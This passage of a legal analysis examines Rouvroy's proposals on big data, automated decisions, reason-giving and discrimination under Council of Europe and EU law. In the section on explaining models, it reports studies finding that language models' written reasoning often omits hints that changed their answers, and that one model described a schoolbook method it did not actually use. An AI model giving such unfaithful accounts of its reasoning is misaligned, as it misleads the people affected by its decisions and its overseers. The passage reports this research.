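Companies object that such limits would hold back innovation. Rouvroy answers that neither Convention 108 nor the European Convention on Human Rights protects a "freedom to innovate". Convention 108 does allow states to restrict people's rights over their data for scientific research and statistics, where the processing poses no risk to those people. In her view, big data does not qualify for this exception, because it can lead to profiles and automated decisions about individuals.

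Rouvroy is right about the texts, but her argument proves less than it seems to. A company can still appeal to property, freedom of expression or, in EU law, the freedom to conduct a business. Innovation can also matter without being a right. De Montjoye and colleagues, who did much to discredit simple anonymisation, want large datasets to be available for work such as fighting malaria, and they warn that a very open-ended definition of personal data could severely limit sharing. Sánchez and colleagues fear that alarm about re-identification will discourage the release of data for research.

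The opposing view is that the law should focus less on how organisations collect data and more on how they use it. Nobody can foresee every valuable use when data are collected, and the harm usually comes later, when someone refuses a loan or raises a price. Consent also takes a lot of effort. Turow and colleagues cite an estimate by Lorrie Faith Cranor and Aleecia McDonald that people who read every privacy policy they encountered online would spend 25 days a year on it. Supporters would require organisations to assess the risks of each use and hold them responsible for the results.

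Uses of data are much harder to see than its collection. A customer who gets a worse offer may never learn that a profile caused it, and the organisation that wants to use the data also judges the risk. Stored data can leak or end up with a new owner, whatever the first holder intended. Limits on collection are crude, but they work even when nobody monitors how the data is used later. This seems a good reason to keep them for personal data, even if extending them to all anonymised data goes too far.

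The 2017 Guidelines combine the two approaches. They keep purpose limitation for personal data, and add that a further use may count as unexpected if it exposes people to different or greater risks than the original purpose involved. Controllers must assess risks to individuals and society, including discrimination, and should consult the authority if the effect on rights may be significant. On minimisation, the Guidelines recommend trying out a design on a limited amount of data first, where feasible, which could show whether a company needs the extra data. The Guidelines move away from Rouvroy by not taking up the extension to anonymised data or the approval of databanks, and by describing individual control as evolving into a broader process of risk assessment.

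### Notices about reuse and prices

Article 7bis of the draft lists what controllers must tell people, including the purposes of the processing and who will receive the data. Rouvroy would add any plan to reuse the data for another purpose, even in anonymised form, and the risk of re-identification. She also wants companies to show customers a clearly visible notice, no later than the offer itself, whenever they use big data to adapt a price, product quality or a bonus to the individual. She considers phrases such as "improvements to customer experience" misleading, because the company's aim is to increase its profits.

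The notice about prices is among her most practical proposals. In the survey by Turow and colleagues, 55% did not know that an American online shop may legally charge people different prices at the same time of day. A notice would give customers a reason to compare prices, though it would not tell them what others pay. Under the Guidelines, controllers should inform people about the possible effects of different uses and publish the results of the risk assessment, with confidential parts in an annex that only the authorities can see, but they do not have to give a notice about prices. Since May 2022, an EU consumer law, Directive 2019/2161, has required online traders to tell consumers when they have personalised a price by automated decision-making.

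### Who has to be able to identify the person

The EU Court of Justice revisited the definition of personal data in *EDPS v SRB* in September 2025. The Single Resolution Board, the EU body that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from a bank's former shareholders and creditors, replaced their names with codes, and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. The Court held that coded data may be personal data for the body that holds the key but not for a recipient that has no reasonable means of identifying anyone.

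The ruling is less favourable to companies than this suggests, because the Court assessed the duty to inform people from the Board's position at the time of collection. The Board knew who the authors were, so it had to tell them about possible recipients, even if Deloitte could not identify them. Rouvroy's proposal to tell people about the reuse of anonymised data when it is collected follows similar reasoning.

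In November 2025 the European Commission proposed, as part of its "digital omnibus", to write a version of this relative test into the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main data protection law. Information would not be personal data for an organisation that could not reasonably identify the person, even if a later recipient could. The proposal needed the approval of the European Parliament and the member states' governments. The change would give legal certainty to researchers who work with coded data, but it would also let a company train a model on another firm's coded records without data protection duties of its own, if it had no reasonable means of identifying anyone. The test in the Guidelines' footnote is instead whether someone uses the data to single people out for a decision, regardless of whether the user can find out who they are.

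## Automated decisions and the right to be given reasons

Article 8 of the draft treaty gave people two rights against automated decisions. If a decision significantly affected someone, an organisation could not base it solely on automated processing without considering that person's views. People could also ask for the "reasoning underlying data processing" when an organisation applied the results to them. Rouvroy considers both rights too weak. The first does not apply if an official signs off on the software's output, and she thinks nobody can provide the reasoning required by the second for self-learning systems.

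### How a recommendation binds an official

Rouvroy uses the term "prescriptive force" for the degree to which a system's output compels or persuades people to act on it. This depends partly on whether the system is meant to inform, recommend or decide, and also on how it physically works. In one example, airport software that detects suspicious behaviour shuts down the lifts and escalators and closes the doors to public areas, instead of just alerting the guards. The guards then have to act whatever they think of the alert, because ignoring it would leave the airport closed.

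More often, an official is formally free to ignore a recommendation. Suppose a benefits officer has 30 files to get through in a day, and a program marks some of them as probable fraud. Disagreeing with the program takes longer than agreeing, which lowers the officer's productivity, and it makes the officer personally responsible if the claimant turns out to be a fraudster. An officer who agrees can blame the software if it is wrong. Rouvroy adds that officials who follow a recommendation don't have to justify anything, while those who depart from it have to defend themselves with arguments at least as quantifiable as the prediction, which rules out appeals to fairness or mercy. She expects officials to eventually lose the ability to judge cases themselves, which would leave them helpless when the system breaks down.

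Rouvroy gives no figures on how often officials defer to software. Wagner describes the same pattern among people who remove content from social media, who often "rubber stamp" what an algorithm has prepared because they lack the time, context or skills to judge the individual case. How much people defer probably varies a lot between workplaces, since managers set the targets and decide whom to blame.

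### Reasoning and reasons

Rouvroy argues that an automated decision can be unjust even if every recorded fact is correct, because the record leaves out the circumstances behind the facts. Looking for errors in the data or the model is therefore not enough. She also expects a person's own account to carry little weight against a score that seems objective.

Rouvroy thinks that knowing the reasoning behind an automated decision would not help the person affected much. Self-learning algorithms work without hypotheses, so what they do is hard to explain in a way people can follow. She doubts that some of these processes count as reasoning at all. Even a perfect account of the algorithm would leave out where the data came from, which instruments recorded them and how they were cleaned. She would instead require the decision-maker to give reasons that take account of the person's specific circumstances,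 beyond what is in the profile.

An invented loan application shows the difference. A bank lends to anyone who scores at least 60 points, and it refuses this applicant.

| Feature | Rule | Applicant | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time at current address | 3 points per year, up to 30 | 1 year | 3 |
| Monthly income | 1 point per €100, up to 40 | €2,400 | 24 |
| Missed payments in the last two years | 30 points if none | None | 30 |
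| Total | | | 57 |

The table is a complete account of the model. The applicant can use it to check her data and to see that another €300 a month or another year at her address would have got her the loan. But it doesn't show why the bank is right to refuse her. Suppose she moved for a promotion. In the bank's records, people who moved recently missed more payments, perhaps because many of them had lost a job or separated from a partner. To justify the refusal, the bank would have to explain why this particular move makes her a bad risk, and if it can't, it should find a better reason or lend her the money.

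Rouvroy proposes rewording Article 8(c) so that people can obtain "the reasons given, in view of his or her specific circumstances". The new right would cover any decision taken on the basis of automated processing, even if an official signed it. But the wording has two weaknesses. It gives people access to reasons without expressly requiring the decision-maker to have any, although Rouvroy's argument clearly calls for such a duty. It also replaces the right to the reasoning instead of adding to it, so the applicant would lose her right to the table, from which she learned that her move counted against her.

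### The burden of proof

A bank could give every rejected applicant a plausible reason and still reject one ethnic group far more often than another, and the individual reasons would not reveal the pattern. Rouvroy points out that victims can hardly prove such discrimination, because the algorithms are opaque and protected by industrial secrecy. The people who use the software usually do not intend to discriminate, and may even have adopted it to avoid their own prejudices. If indirect discrimination is suspected, or the system is too opaque to check, she wants its users to prove that it has no discriminatory effects.

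Her addition to Article 8bis(2) goes further than this argument. States would have to ensure that controllers, and others who receive the data, demonstrate to the supervisory authority that their automated decisions have no discriminatory effects incompatible with Article 14 of the European Convention on Human Rights. This duty would apply even if no one suspected discrimination, so a bank would have to check its results routinely, using sensitive data such as its customers' ethnic origin.

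Rouvroy has a doubt about this proposal, because the European Convention binds states and it is unclear how far Article 14 applies when one private party discriminates against another. A state may be responsible for failing to act, depending on how the Strasbourg court interprets the article. She makes both her amendments conditional on resolving this uncertainty, which is odd because a duty to give reasons does not need Article 14.

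Article 14 is also limited because it forbids discrimination only in the enjoyment of the rights in the European Convention, which include no right to a loan or a job. Rouvroy quotes this limit but does not discuss it. Protocol No. 12 contains a broader ban, but fewer than half of the Council's member states have ratified it. Rouvroy could have avoided both problems by proposing a ban on discriminatory effects in the data protection treaty itself.

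### How well a model can be explained

Since 2016, researchers have weakened the claim that nobody can give a useful account of a self-learning system. *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, by Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell (2017), proposed telling people what small change in their data would have led to a different outcome. A company can find such a change by running the model again with altered inputs, even if it does not understand how the model works. In the loan example, telling the applicant about the missing €300 is an explanation of this kind.

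Counterfactuals can also leave out relevant factors, because several different changes may reverse a decision and the company chooses which to report. If the bank mentions only the €300, the applicant may never learn that her move mattered. In a report published in the Council of Europe's *Artificial Intelligence and Data Protection* (2019), Mantelero discusses a similar method in which people try out different inputs themselves. He warns that it can mislead them about which inputs are relevant. He also notes that companies keep updating their algorithms, while a disclosure describes the algorithm at one moment.

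Language models can describe their own reasoning, but these descriptions are often incomplete, so they don't fully solve the problem of giving reasons for automated decisions. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic added hints to test questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39%.

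Researchers can sometimes get a better account by examining the model's internal calculations. Jack Lindsey and colleagues (2025), also at Anthropic, did this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, it combined a rough estimate of the sum with a separate calculation of the last digit. But when asked how it got the answer, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school. The researchers' method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

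Many credit scores come from much simpler models, and Rouvroy's objection was too strong for those even in 2016. She was right that no one can fully explain the most complex systems, though a partial explanation can still help someone contest a decision.

### Reasons made up afterwards

People also give unreliable accounts of their own decisions. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed participants pairs of photographs and asked which face they found more attractive. Sometimes the experimenters secretly handed them the photograph they had not chosen and asked them to explain their choice. Participants noticed no more than 26% of the switches. In many of the other cases, they readily gave reasons for a choice they had not made.

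Rouvroy's own account of prescriptive force makes this a serious problem for her remedy. An officer who followed a recommendation to save time has no other reason to give and will have to invent one. Wagner doubts that people who approve such decisions can give a reasoned argument for them. A bank could also have software write a letter giving plausible reasons for every refusal.

But a reason can be useful even if it did not motivate the official. Courts that review administrative decisions can ask whether the stated reason is true, relevant and lawful without knowing what the official was thinking. If the bank writes that a recent move suggests unstable circumstances, the applicant can send it the letter of promotion that explains the move. She could also point to a customer who moved for the same reason and got a loan. A duty to give reasons would also correct part of the imbalance that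 Rouvroy describes, because officials would have to justify following a recommendation as well as departing from it.

This seems a good answer when the injustice concerns one person's circumstances. It works less well against discrimination, because a decision-maker can choose selectively among true and relevant reasons. Detecting that selectivity requires figures for whole groups, so both of Rouvroy's amendments are needed.

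### The two meta-rights

In her conclusions, Rouvroy calls for the law to guarantee two "meta-rights", which she describes as capacities that allow people to debate and challenge rules. The first is the ability to disobey, or not to do everything that algorithms project. The second is the responsibility to account for one's own actions, decisions and intentions in spite of profiles and recommendations. Both rest on the observation that people do not always do what they are statistically disposed to do. Rouvroy developed the idea of meta-rights in a 2010 article with the philosopher Thomas Berns.

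A court could fairly easily apply the right to account for oneself, because it resembles the right to a hearing. If a tax office penalises someone because of a profile without asking them for an explanation, a judge can cancel the penalty and order a hearing. But Rouvroy also wants the law to respect people's reticence, so this right should not become a duty, with officials treating silence as proof that the profile was correct.

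The right to disobey is harder to apply. Because a prediction is not an order, people can defy it only by proving it wrong, and a rejected borrower never gets the chance to do so by repaying. A court could use the right to stop the state from detaining people for crimes that a model predicts they will commit, but existing rights to liberty and to the presumption of innocence already cover much of this. If the right also applied to banks, it could rule out most lending decisions, since lenders have to predict who will repay.

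Rouvroy proposes no treaty wording for either meta-right. The meta-rights would probably be more useful to judges as a guide to interpreting other rights. For example, a judge could hold that an organisation has taken someone's views "into consideration" only if those views could have changed the result.

### What the Council of Europe adopted

The governments adopted neither amendment. Article 9 of the Council of Europe's *Convention 108+* (2018) still gives people a right to the "reasoning underlying data processing", and Article 10 has no clause on discriminatory effects. Controllers must be able to demonstrate that they comply with the Convention, which requires fair processing. A supervisory authority might interpret this as requiring them to show that their processing doesn't discriminate, but it would have to argue for that interpretation. Controllers must also examine the likely impact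 on people's rights before processing data, though the explanatory report allows them to do this "without excessive formalities".

The right to be heard still covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. It does not apply if a law authorises the decision and provides suitable safeguards. The right to know the reasoning behind a decision has neither of these limits, so people can also use it when an official has approved the software's recommendation.

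The explanatory report changed more than Article 9 itself did. The Council of Europe's *Draft Explanatory Report* (2015) used the example of credit scoring, saying that borrowers should learn the logic that led to a yes or no, "and not simply information on the decision itself". Rouvroy gives these two kinds of information almost the opposite priority. The draft also gave trade secrets as a possible ground for limiting the right to learn the logic. In the final commentary on Article 9, the Council of Europe dropped the mention of trade secrets and added that people should learn the consequences of the reasoning, particularly where algorithms are involved.

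The final explanatory report also allows people to argue that a profile is irrelevant to their particular situation, which would help the borrower who moved for a promotion. This resembles Rouvroy's argument, but it was already in the draft of June 2015, more than six months before she completed her report, so it is weak evidence of her influence.

The Council of Europe's 2017 Guidelines come closer to Rouvroy's proposals. Where a decision may significantly affect someone's rights, a human decision-maker should, on request, explain the reasoning and its consequences for that person. This makes a human responsible for the explanation, but the explanation is still about the data processing. Decisions should also take into account "all the circumstances concerning the data", whereas Rouvroy was concerned with the person's circumstances.

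The Guidelines also protect decision-makers' freedom to depart from a recommendation "on the basis of reasonable arguments". These arguments need not be quantifiable, which addresses one of Rouvroy's complaints. But the Guidelines do not require reasonable arguments from officials who follow a recommendation, so part of the imbalance remains.

The rule on discrimination comes closest to Rouvroy's argument. If there are indications from which one may presume direct or indirect discrimination, controllers and processors should demonstrate that there was none. This is weaker than her treaty amendment, which required no such indications. The Council of Europe's staff based their first draft on her report, but the EU's Race Equality Directive of 2000 had already shifted the burden of proof in nearly the same words, so the drafters could have taken the rule from there.

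In January 2019 the T-PD adopted guidelines on artificial intelligence, which the Council of Europe published together with Mantelero's report. The guidelines again give people a right to information about the reasoning and its consequences. In them, the T-PD also warned that relying too much on AI and being afraid to challenge its suggestions can undermine human decision-making, and it asked policymakers to preserve officials' freedom not to follow a recommendation. It no longer made that freedom conditional on reasonable arguments.

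Mantelero's explanation resembles the idea of prescriptive force. He argues that the presence of a human is not enough in itself, because officials trust the apparent objectivity of mathematics, hold subordinate positions and may fear sanctions if they ignore the result. In this passage he cites the American legal scholars Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman rather than Rouvroy. He cites a 2016 work by Rouvroy elsewhere in his report, for a general warning about data-driven solutions.

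The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024, will bind the states that ratify it. Under Article 14, affected people should receive enough information to contest decisions that an AI system made or "substantially informed", which includes decisions by an official who relies heavily on a system's recommendation. States have more freedom in how they apply the treaty to private companies than to public authorities. The treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, and it was not yet in force at the start of 2026.

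### The European Union's approach

In *SCHUFA* (December 2023), the EU Court of Justice gave legal effect to something like prescriptive force. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had calculated a score for a woman whose loan application a bank then refused. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and the bank made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision under the General Data Protection Regulation if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise there would be a gap in legal protection, because the agency would not count as the decision-maker and the bank would not know how the score was calculated.

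In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A counterfactual explanation, showing how different data would have changed the result, could be enough, but a complex formula would not. If the company invokes trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which weighs the interests on both sides. The judgment supports a right that Rouvroy thought unrealistic, but it would not oblige the bank in the loan example to explain why a promotion should count against anyone.

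Article 86 of the EU's AI Act comes closer to what Rouvroy wanted. People can ask the organisation that used a high-risk system to explain the system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken". The right covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects in most of the high-risk areas the Act lists, including recruitment and credit scoring. It does not expressly require reasons that fit the person's circumstances, though an explanation of the decision's main elements could hardly leave out circumstances the person had raised.

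The Act set Article 86 to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. For the listed areas, the delay would last until December 2027 at the latest. The proposal left the date for Article 86 unchanged, but the right is of little use until those rules apply.
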